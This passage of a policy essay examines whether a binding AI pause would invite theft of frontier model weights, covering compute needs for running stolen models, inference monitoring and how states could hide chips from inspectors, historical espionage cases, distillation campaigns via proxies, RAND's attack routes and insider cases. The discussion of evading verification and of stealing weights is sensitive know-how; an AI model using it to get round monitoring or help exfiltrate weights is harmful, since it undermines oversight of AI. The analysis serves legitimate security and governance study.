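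That recommendation is for serving many customers efficiently, and a thief can manage with much less. On 27 July 2026, AMD (2026) reported running Kimi K3 on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips and checking it on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The settings allowed up to 64 requests at a time, each limited to roughly 16,000 tokens. AMD made no claims about speed. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide for a widely used free program that runs AI models, also gives eight of the newest Nvidia or AMD chips as the minimum. It lists 16 older Nvidia H200s as an alternative and recommends several servers for production traffic.

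The table compares these set-ups with the 16 H100 equivalents that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. The equivalents are rough estimates based on how fast the chips calculate.

| Set-up | Memory | H100 equivalents | Could it run Kimi K3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1.3 TB | 16 | No, too little memory |
| 16 H200s | 2.3 TB | 16 | Yes |
| 8 of the newest Nvidia or AMD chips | 2.3 to 2.5 TB | about 20 | Yes |
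| 64 H200s, the least Moonshot recommends | 9 TB | 64 | Yes, for many users |

The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has much more memory, so 16 of them could run Kimi K3 without exceeding a limit based on speed. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as a defence against training spread over many small sites. Such a cap would also make large stolen models harder to run. A closed model three times the size of Kimi K3, stored the same way, would need at least 34 H200s, about twice the MIRI limit. The limit therefore works better against very large models, unless the thief can compress them.

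Most serious groups could afford the chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000, so 64 would cost about $2 million at the same price per chip. Renting is easier, and cloud companies such as Hyperstack and Lambda publish guides to running Kimi K3. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips would cost about $1,150 a day and 64 about $4,600. A ransomware gang could afford either, though it would have to get past the cloud company's checks on customers.

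Running a stolen model also takes know-how. AMD and vLLM had to adapt their software to Kimi K3's new design, even though its developer wanted them to succeed. A closed model has no public software built for it, so a thief with only the weights would have to steal the company's software or write a replacement. States have engineers who can do this. Criminals might manage it with the help of a good coding model, but it would take them longer.

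### What would inspectors notice?

If a pause limits only training, a state would not need to hide the chips that run a stolen model. Inspectors would be looking for large training runs, so the state could run the model in a declared data centre alongside its ordinary AI services. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour a form of monitoring that would make this easy. Inspectors would restrict the data going in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips could still run a model for users but not take part efficiently in a large training run. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast interconnections, twice the minimum that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3.

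Catching a stolen model would require monitoring inference as well. Barnett describes two ways. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or they could verify that chips run only approved models. The second check should catch stolen weights in a declared data centre even if the thief used them for harmless work. Small clusters would be harder to monitor, because a set of 16 chips can run a copy of the model without connecting to any other set, so a state could spread many copies over many buildings.

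Scher and Thiergart propose another way to monitor inference, which is to use strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and watch that data centre closely. The method fails if someone has already stolen the weights.

A developer has a few ways of recognising its own model. Banerjee suggests training it to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. The developer could then type the phrase into any suspicious model that appeared online and check for the expected response. This would work against someone who published the weights or sold access to the public, but not against an intelligence service that kept the model to itself. The developer might still suspect a theft if attackers began doing things that no public model could do. Woodward and Rogoyski report that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But an attack alone might not show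 which model was behind it, and someone using the model to break codes would not need to attack anyone's network.

### How far could a hidden project get?

Governments could also keep some chips away from inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock. Barnett says that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

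The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed modelling of what a state could do with hidden chips during a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group expects the United States and China to trace 98.5% of existing chips under Plan A. If China hid the other 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself rapidly. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, gives a lower median estimate, that a competent Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5% of world computing power. It still puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side's hand, at around 20%, compared with about 50% for the deal breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years.

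The estimate of the traceable share may be too high. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips alone is twice the 1.5% that Plan A would fail to trace, and its upper estimate is about five times that 1.5%. These figures are compatible if investigators trace many of the smuggled chips, or if the world's stock grows so much before a deal that chips smuggled by 2025 are a small part of it. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that about 99% of computing power for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not progress as fast as the open projects.

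Half a percent of the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 110,000 H100 equivalents. In groups of 64, they could run about 1,700 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, each handling many tasks at once. They could also train a model from scratch, completing the earlier example of a 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about 16 days if they could work together efficiently. Stolen weights would give a project of this size a head start.

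A smaller project would depend on stolen weights. A thousand hidden chips would need nearly five years for the same training run, but with the weights they could run 15 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 at once. A smaller number of chips would also be easier to hide. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a group of 64 chips draws 90 kilowatts, compared with more than 150 megawatts for 110,000.

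*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* also estimates how much progress would leak from the legal projects to covert ones. It assumes that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data, and half from more training compute, which is the half that a thief of weights obtains. If developers published all their training code and algorithms, 67% of the progress in algorithms and data would leak. (The post's table labels that column "defended", but the totals add up only if it shows the share that leaks.) In that case, with 90% of the weights protected, about 38% of all progress would reach covert projects, including only five percentage points from weights.

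But that calculation averages over many models, and a project that stole the best one would get all of its weights. Setting the protection of weights to zero in the same calculation raises the leak from 38% to about 84%, or from 7% to 57% under the strictest option, which also keeps algorithms secret. These figures extend the author's rough estimates and assume that the project has enough chips to use what it steals. They suggest that Plan A's forecast for covert projects depends heavily on weight security, especially if governments also keep algorithms secret.

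### Who would be short of chips?

Great powers have enough chips to run a stolen model in declared data centres if inspectors check only training, and probably enough hidden chips to run it if inspectors check inference too. Weights would be worth more to them during a binding pause, especially to a government prepared to break it, because stolen weights would help its secret research as well as its spies. But even a great power could run short of chips for that research, since inspectors would confine it to a small fraction of the world's chips.

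A smaller state could run a stolen model for its intelligence service or cyber defenders on a few dozen chips, which most governments already have or could buy. Serving a whole economy would take far more chips, so the theft would not give the state a national AI industry. The state would also probably be unable to improve the model. Monitoring of inference would hinder a small state more than a great power, because the small state has fewer chips and fewer places to hide them.

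Criminals can rent the chips they need today, so before a pause, the need for chips does little to stop them from using stolen weights. A pause could change that if all new chips went to monitored facilities and cloud companies had to check which models their customers ran. A gang would then have only the unmonitored chips it could buy second-hand or smuggle, though these might still be enough to run one copy of a medium-sized model. If inspectors checked only training, criminals could keep renting chips, and a stolen model would become more valuable to them as open-weight models stopped improving.

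Chip controls mainly prevent small groups from using a stolen model on a large scale or improving it. They would not stop someone who wants to publish the weights, or remove the motive of a thief who has no chips but knows a buyer who does. To stop a great power or someone who intends to publish the weights, a pause would have to rely on protecting the weights themselves.

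## Have earlier bans and embargoes led to more spying?

Nobody has tried a long binding pause on AI, so evidence on how governments would react must come from countries that could not buy a technology and struggled to build it. Historians know most about the Soviet bloc under the Western embargo, because many of its spies' records later became available. Pakistan's centrifuge programme is a case of theft under a treaty meant to stop a technology from spreading. The most recent example is China's AI companies, which cannot freely buy the best American chips. In each case, the countries that withheld the technology kept developing it, which they could not do under a binding pause.

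### The embargo and Line X

From the late 1940s, Western governments kept a shared list of goods that their companies could not sell to communist countries. CoCom, the committee that ran the list, started with arms and later added civilian products with military uses, including computers. The Soviet Union was strong in pure science but poor at turning it into products. According to Gus Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier*, the country was more than a decade behind the West in computers and microelectronics in the early 1970s. Weiss worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council and proposed one of the operations he describes, so his account is partly a memoir.

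In 1970, the Soviet leadership set up a KGB unit, Directorate T, to collect Western science and technology. Military and scientific planners gave its operating arm, Line X, lists of what they needed. Western governments learned the scale of the effort in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated the stolen material, began passing documents to French intelligence. Vetrov, code-named Farewell, supplied about 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and showed that Line X had obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of the items on its lists.

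The embargo influenced what those lists contained. Weiss led a review that produced new American export rules in March 1974. The rules let companies sell somewhat more powerful computers than before but banned sales of the largest, which were useful for nuclear weapons calculations and codebreaking. They also restricted the sale of know-how. Soviet engineers then had to design large computers themselves, and Line X supplied what they could not work out.

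But Line X was already four years old by then. Soviet spies had collected German industrial technology in the 1920s and American atomic secrets in the 1940s, before CoCom existed. Better relations also made their work easier. During the détente of the 1970s, the American and Soviet governments set up joint commissions on subjects from agriculture to computers, and Line X put its own people into the Soviet delegations. In one agricultural delegation of 100, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. A verified pause would also involve regular visits by foreign experts, in this case to data centres, and some of those experts might be working for an intelligence service.

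Despite all this spying, the Soviet Union did not catch up with the West. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who wrote in 1994 that the country had trailed Western standards in computers and microelectronics by 15 years. Line X never acquired the design of a supercomputer. Soviet factories had to reproduce what the spies brought home, and by the time they did, Western companies had moved on to newer technology. Someone who stole model weights during a binding pause would have neither problem, because weights don't have to be manufactured and the frontier would not advance.

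### What the Stasi's files show

Economists can study East Germany's spying in more detail because a Stasi database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. The Stasi, East Germany's ministry for state security, used it to log the scientific and technical reports that informants in the West sent home. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, matched these reports with industrial statistics from East and West Germany. The database holds 189,725 reports from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, though the paper's main analysis starts in 1970. Half the informants sent four reports or fewer, but one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

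Stasi evaluators tagged each report with keywords such as "microcomputer" or "metallurgy". Glitz and Meyersson sorted the 2,000 most common keywords by industry, which let them assign about 152,000 reports to at least one of 16 sectors. Around 100,000 of these concerned computers, electronics and office machines. They then estimated each sector's total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In simplified form, their main equation is

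change in gap = ρ·(S/Y) + η·P − θ·(starting gap) + sector and year effects

The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity minus the logarithm of East German productivity. The equation models how this gap changes over three years. S is the number of reports about the sector in the previous three years, and Y is the sector's East German output in millions of euros. P is the difference between the two countries' patent applications relative to output, a stand-in for research spending. The sector and year effects remove lasting differences between industries and shocks that hit all industries at once. If spying helped East Germany, ρ should be negative.

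Glitz and Meyersson studied East Germany's industrial espionage against West Germany. They estimated that each additional informant report per million euros of a sector's output narrowed the productivity gap between the two countries in that sector by about 4.9 percentage points over three years. By that estimate, an increase of one standard deviation, about 1.4 reports per million euros, narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points.

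The main estimate could be misleading if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, or if the most inventive Western industries offered more to steal. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson looked for changes in the flow of reports that the Stasi had not chosen to make. One method predicted the flow from informants who were already active in 1970. The other used the loss of reports when productive informants stopped, often for reasons such as retirement or a lost job. The two estimates were −0.066 and −0.121, larger in magnitude than the main estimate but not statistically distinguishable from it. As a further check, they tested whether Stasi reports predicted how 18 other developed countries fared against West Germany, and found no overall effect.

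Spying brought East Germany only a modest benefit over two decades. West German industry was still about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989. The 2017 version of the study implies that without spying, East German productivity would have been about 6% lower relative to West Germany's. The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020), raised this estimate to 13.3%. In electronics, the Stasi's main target, spying only slowed East Germany's decline relative to West Germany. West German productivity in the sector rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, and the 2017 version estimates it would have reached 6.6 times without the spying.

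Most of the benefit came from a few reports. The Stasi began grading reports in 1980 and gave its top grade, "very valuable", to only 2.8% of those it assessed, but these had by far the largest effect per report. Spying helped most in sectors where East German productivity was already close to West Germany's, presumably because engineers there could use what they received. The weights of a frontier model would be an extreme case of a very valuable report, and using them would require much less of the engineers who received them.

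Spying replaced some of East Germany's own research. One extra report per million euros of output reduced a sector's patent applications over the next three years by 0.115 per million. An increase of one standard deviation in reports would have reduced applications by about 0.16, or half the average of 0.31. This estimate is less certain than the one for productivity. Meyersson, in remarks carried by OODA Loop, called spying "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader". The estimate is also consistent with the work of the historian Kristie Macrakis, who considered the programme a failure because it diverted resources from invention and because secrecy is bad for science.

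In a race, a country that steals technology puts itself at a disadvantage by neglecting its own research. A binding pause would largely remove that disadvantage, because the agreement would already forbid much of the research that spying displaces. A country that only wanted to keep up would also find that easier if nobody else were moving ahead.

### Did the embargo cause the spying?

Drawing on earlier historical work, Glitz and Meyersson describe East German industrial spying as largely a response to the embargo. They do not test this view statistically, but the number of reports the Stasi received each year offers a rough check. It fell from 12,145 in 1971 to 6,740 in 1979, then rose to 15,658 in 1988. The rise fits the theory, because the United States tightened controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and again after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981. But the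 theory does not explain why the Stasi received more reports in 1971, when détente was under way, than in any other year until 1987. East Germany's leaders also decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computing, which would have made them want Western secrets even without an embargo.

Glitz and Meyersson did not find that spying helped East Germany most in the sectors where it had the greatest difficulty importing. That pattern would be expected if being denied a technology made its secrets more valuable. They suggest that stolen know-how may be more useful together with imported goods, which would mean that an embargo makes secrets both more desirable and harder to exploit. A pause with tight controls on chips might likewise make stolen weights more desirable but harder to use.

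East Germany also had good reason to spy even without an embargo, because spying cost so little compared with its benefits. The last head of its foreign intelligence service put the annual operating budget in the late 1980s at around 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. Glitz and Meyersson estimate the benefits in 1988 at about 7.3 billion West German marks. Even if the true benefit was a tenth of that and the true cost was several times the stated budget, the spying paid for itself. An embargo could still make such a country spy more.

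More recent cases suggest the same. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) collects 164 publicly known incidents of economic spying against American companies from 1995 to 2024. China benefited from 80% of them, though this may overstate its share, since American prosecutors ran a programme aimed specifically at China from 2018 to 2022. Some of these cases took place long before the United States restricted AI chips, and some involved ordinary products. A manager at an American sprinkler company's plant in China gave a local competitor its pricing strategy, and a technical director at an American paint company copied trade secrets to take to a new job at a Japanese rival's Shanghai office. When Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act in 1996, it was worried about France, an ally that wanted its own computer industry.

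Kao and Tadepalli also found that revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years at companies that lost secrets, but not at companies that foiled an attempt. The revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, which the researchers interpret as a sign that theft does most harm where the key technology is established. A long pause would make frontier AI more like those industries, because the best models would stay the best for years. The study measures victims' losses rather than thieves' gains, but it supports the idea that a secret is worth more when nothing newer is about to replace it.

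### Stolen centrifuges

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He translated technical documents as part of his job, which gave him access to the centrifuge designs. He offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister in 1974 and returned home at the end of 1975 with copied designs and knowledge of which firms made the parts. Pakistan produced highly enriched uranium in the 1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

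Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war to India, and India's nuclear test in May 1974 made the programme more urgent. Being denied the technology had little to do with why Pakistan wanted a bomb, but it did affect how Pakistan tried to get one. No company would knowingly have sold it an enrichment plant for weapons, and France, under American pressure, later backed out of supplying a plant to extract plutonium. A state without a frontier model might be in a similar position during a pause if a hostile neighbour already had one.

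Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea from the late 1980s until investigators exposed it in 2003 and 2004. Its customers still had to build and run thousands of delicate machines, and Libya never got a working enrichment plant. Someone who bought stolen weights would need only chips and a few capable engineers to run them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles a pause in that it lets the countries that are ahead keep what they have while the others promise not to catch up. Pakistan never signed it, so the treaty did not bind the country responsible for the theft. The treaty also let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons, whereas a binding pause would halt the leading AI developers as well as everyone behind them. Halting the leaders might make a pause seem fairer to the countries behind, and so reduce the resentment that can motivate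 theft, but it would also keep stolen weights valuable for longer.

### Chip controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Like CoCom, the controls deny one side the means of catching up while the other continues. Chinese developers have responded partly by trying to use Chinese chips. DeepSeek's V4 model came out late because the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei's Ascend processor, according to Lawfare. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, which it could still get because Chinese companies have older ones and some chips get past the controls. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips suggests that smuggling accounts for a large share of the chips that get past.

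Chip bans clearly lead to smuggling, because a company that could buy chips legally would not pay smugglers for them. But the smugglers' customers want to train or run their own models, so smuggling is stronger evidence of demand for computing power than of demand for other developers' weights. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V4 is about three to six months behind the best models, so the company has little to gain from stealing weights while it can keep training its own models.

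### The distillation campaigns

Distillation has also given Chinese developers a legal grey area between training models independently and stealing them. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic described coordinated distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that a White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to evade detection. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) recounts that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models.

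The most detailed official accusation is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint US advisory issued on 8 September. The agencies said that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

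American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly went through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If one route closed, automated systems switched to another. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

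The agencies' account has some inconsistencies. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so neither could have helped train the original R1, released in January 2025, though they might have contributed to later versions. Moonshot's alleged sources include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. These problems weaken parts of the list, but not the general accusation, which the American companies had already made based on their own records.

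China's government rejected the advisory the next day. The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in computing power, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In these reports, neither ministry addressed the alleged use of proxies to get around the restrictions.

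Chip controls probably encouraged distillation, since a company short of chips has more reason to learn from a model that somebody else paid to train. But distillation also saves money for companies with plenty of chips, and developers elsewhere use it too, as the commerce ministry points out. The use of proxies is more clearly a result of denied access, because Chinese companies would hardly need them if they could open accounts in their own names.

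### Would the distillers steal weights?

In written testimony to a congressional committee, Mahmood called the methods that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives use to take American AI "inherently escalatory", and expected China's security services eventually to give them substantial support. On this view, distillation is an early step towards more serious theft. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* adds some evidence of official interest, describing Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 on how to copy the step-by-step reasoning of leading models without being detected. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese military, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote much of the work on avoiding detection.

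The campaigns show that Chinese developers want the capabilities of American models and will break the owners' rules to get them, but not that the same companies would break into a data centre. Opening accounts through a proxy violates a contract, and the usual penalty is losing the accounts. Stealing weights is a serious crime that could bring sanctions or worse, and the executive summary of the September advisory contains no allegation of it. As long as distillation keeps Chinese models within months of the frontier, developers have a less risky substitute and so less reason to steal weights.

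A binding pause would not necessarily end distillation. Training an existing model of one trillion weights on ten billion tokens of another model's answers, roughly the scale the agencies describe, would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, at six operations per weight for each token. The MIRI draft would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, so this run would be permitted, though it would need approval. Inspectors could check how much computation the run used more easily than where the answers came from. A pause with that limit would therefore leave some of the substitute available, at least for models that the public can use.

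Outsiders need to query a model to distill it, so distillation would not be a substitute for stealing models that companies kept internal throughout a pause.

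## How could the weights be taken, and what does a pause change for insiders?

Stealing weights from a company that guards them usually takes several steps, such as getting a password, using it to reach a more sensitive part of the network, and moving a very large file out without setting off an alarm. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report that set out RAND's five security levels (RAND, 2024), lists 38 routes that could get a thief at least part of the way. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, most of them from national security agencies, the security industry and frontier AI companies. They listed a route if they found evidence that it had been used in a real attack, if several experts said it had been used secretly, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work.

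Six of the list's nine categories, with 23 routes, mainly concern networks, software and suppliers. Two more, with ten routes, depend on physical access or intercepting signals. The last covers five ways of using people, though insiders can also help with many of the other routes.

### Which attackers can use which routes?

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation, and each class can do everything the weaker ones can. The experts scored how likely a single operation was to succeed by each route against an average technology company with only basic security. They judged eight routes infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, which consist of state services and state-backed groups. That leaves up to 30 routes open to criminals, insiders and amateurs.

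RAND generally introduces a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could use the route it blocks, so the recommended defences roughly indicate which attackers can use which routes. The table's examples for the first four classes follow from those defences, and the last comes from the description of top state operations.

| Class | Who belongs to it | Examples of routes it adds |
|---|---|---|
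| 1 | Hobbyists, and better hackers attacking at random | Outdated software, weak passwords |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Deceptive emails, lost devices, careless suppliers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Staff access, hidden devices, software flaws unknown to the maker |
| 4 | Leading state services in their standard operations | Signals leaking from equipment, compromised hardware |
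| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Methods developed for one target, some unknown to defenders |

These judgements date from 2024, and AI has since made some of the harder routes easier. Finding a previously unknown flaw used to take a skilled team, but the strongest models can now do it. A criminal group with such a model might manage attacks that only a state could have carried out two years ago.

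The experts largely agreed about digital break-ins and what weaker attackers can do, but disagreed much more about physical, supplier and human routes and about the abilities of top states. RAND warns that its assessments may be too low, because most advanced intruders stay hidden for years and because many of the national security experts said the public never hears of the vast majority of major state operations.

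### Networks, suppliers and partners

An intruder can exploit flaws in a company's software, trick employees into giving up their passwords, or attack the system that controls who can log in. Sometimes it is easier to look for a second copy of the weights that the company guards less well. An intruder can also bypass the company's own defences by going through its suppliers, because its code includes other people's software and its vendors hold information about it. AI systems that work inside a company's network could also become a route to the weights.

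The weights of at least one leading model have already leaked permanently, and RAND thinks a second model may count too. The examples it cites are a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. If a pause left the best models with a few companies, others might ask for copies for research or government use, and each outside copy would add people who could leak it.

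State services have lower costs as well as more skill. They maintain their tools and teams between operations, so attacking one more target costs them much less than building the capability from scratch. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, according to RAND. For such a service, C in the earlier calculation may be small enough to make an attempt worthwhile even in a race. A pause would have more effect on the decisions of attackers who have to buy or build what they need.

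### Physical access

The physical routes range from planting a small device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, though somebody has to get it into the building. Others, such as reading the faint signals computers give off, need a state's resources.

Most of this analysis assumes a foreign thief who wants to stay hidden. RAND adds that a company would find it much harder to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically. The government of the country where the servers are located could demand a copy. During a binding pause, a government that wanted a strong model for a covert project might find it easier to take one from its own companies than from a foreign rival.

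### What insiders have taken so far

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is the best documented case of insider theft at an AI company. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to trial evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a networking card. As far as published accounts show, they did not include model weights.

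Early on, the Chinese company Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large models, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

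A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts carried up to ten years each. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the American government sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, and three funds and companies affiliated with MiraclePlus (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

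Courts can be harsher. An engineer who took more than 3,600 files on missile detection from a California company was sentenced to 46 months after pleading guilty to one count, according to the Department of Justice. But Ding's sentence is now a precedent for insiders considering stealing AI secrets, and it suggests that E, the expected penalty, may be low for someone whose link to a foreign government is hard to prove.

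Other cases of 2025 and 2026 remain allegations in the published accounts:

- In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former researcher Xuechen Li over secrets about its Grok model. According to the complaint, described in Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of shares and later admitted the theft in writing.
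- In February 2026, prosecutors charged two sisters who had worked at Google, and the husband of one of them, with stealing secrets about the processor in Google's Pixel phones. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that both sisters later joined another technology firm.
- In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI over confidential information about devices. It alleged that a software bug had let an engineer who moved to OpenAI keep access to Apple's servers for weeks after leaving, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026).

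The most serious recent case looks more like traditional spying. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder hidden in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reported that staff had found a second recorder in a bag with his identification. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

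Prosecutors have since alleged that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that his wife and son left the country on plane tickets bought by a Saudi military official, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Moon (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, that prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones. If the allegations are true, the case is an example of spying for a country that does not lead in AI. The recorder was planted around 28 September, during OpenAI's second pause. Nothing published suggests that the pause prompted it, and security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times that month.

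The public cases mostly involve designs, code and conversations, perhaps because these are useful to someone about to build a competing product and easier to carry than a terabyte of weights. But these cases include only people who were caught and publicly accused, and a company might not know if a careful spy had taken its weights.

### Would a pause close the usual market?

Ding and Li allegedly took secrets that would have been useful in their next jobs. So did some insiders in older industries, such as the paint chemist who moved to a rival's office in Shanghai. A binding pause would shrink the market for such secrets, because no lawful employer could use a better training method in a large new run. A respectable company also couldn't openly run a stolen model. Theft to advance a career should therefore become less common.

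A one-sided pause would have the opposite effect. Researchers whose employer had paused could join a competitor that was still training models, and some would take files with them. They would also take what they remembered, which courts cannot easily recover.

The buyers left under a binding pause would be covert projects, intelligence services and people who need a model they can use in secret. Someone who brought the skill to improve the weights as well as the weights themselves would be especially valuable to a covert project. An insider might not have to find a government, because a broker could connect them with customers they would never meet. In February 2026, the United States sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian business that brokered trade secrets stolen from an American company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*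 (2026).

### Shares and lay-offs

Employees who own shares they can't yet sell have a strong financial reason not to steal the weights, but a pause can weaken it by lowering the share price. Suppose an engineer would lose $6 million in shares if the company discovered a theft, and considers the other consequences, including prison, as bad as losing another $4 million. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected penalty is $5 million, so a $4 million offer is too low. If a pause cuts the share price by 60%, the expected penalty falls to $3.2 million, less than the offer. The buyer may also offer more, since a three-year binding pause could make the model worth about four times as much. These numbers are invented, and most employees would refuse any offer, but a foreign intelligence service needs only one to accept.

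The share price might not fall that far. A company that owned one of the best models would be safe from newer competitors while the pause held, and would save the cost of training a successor. Li's case also suggests that a rising share price does not guarantee loyalty, because an employee who has already sold shares has less to lose.

Lay-offs create grievances but also remove access, as losing a job did for some of the Stasi's informants. The dangerous period runs from the first rumours of lay-offs until the company closes the accounts, and the bug Apple alleges suggests that this period can last longer than the company intends. Companies could shorten it by withdrawing access to the weights before announcing any cuts. The pauses of 2026 lasted only days or weeks, so they are little guide to how months without work would affect research staff.

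### Anger and conviction

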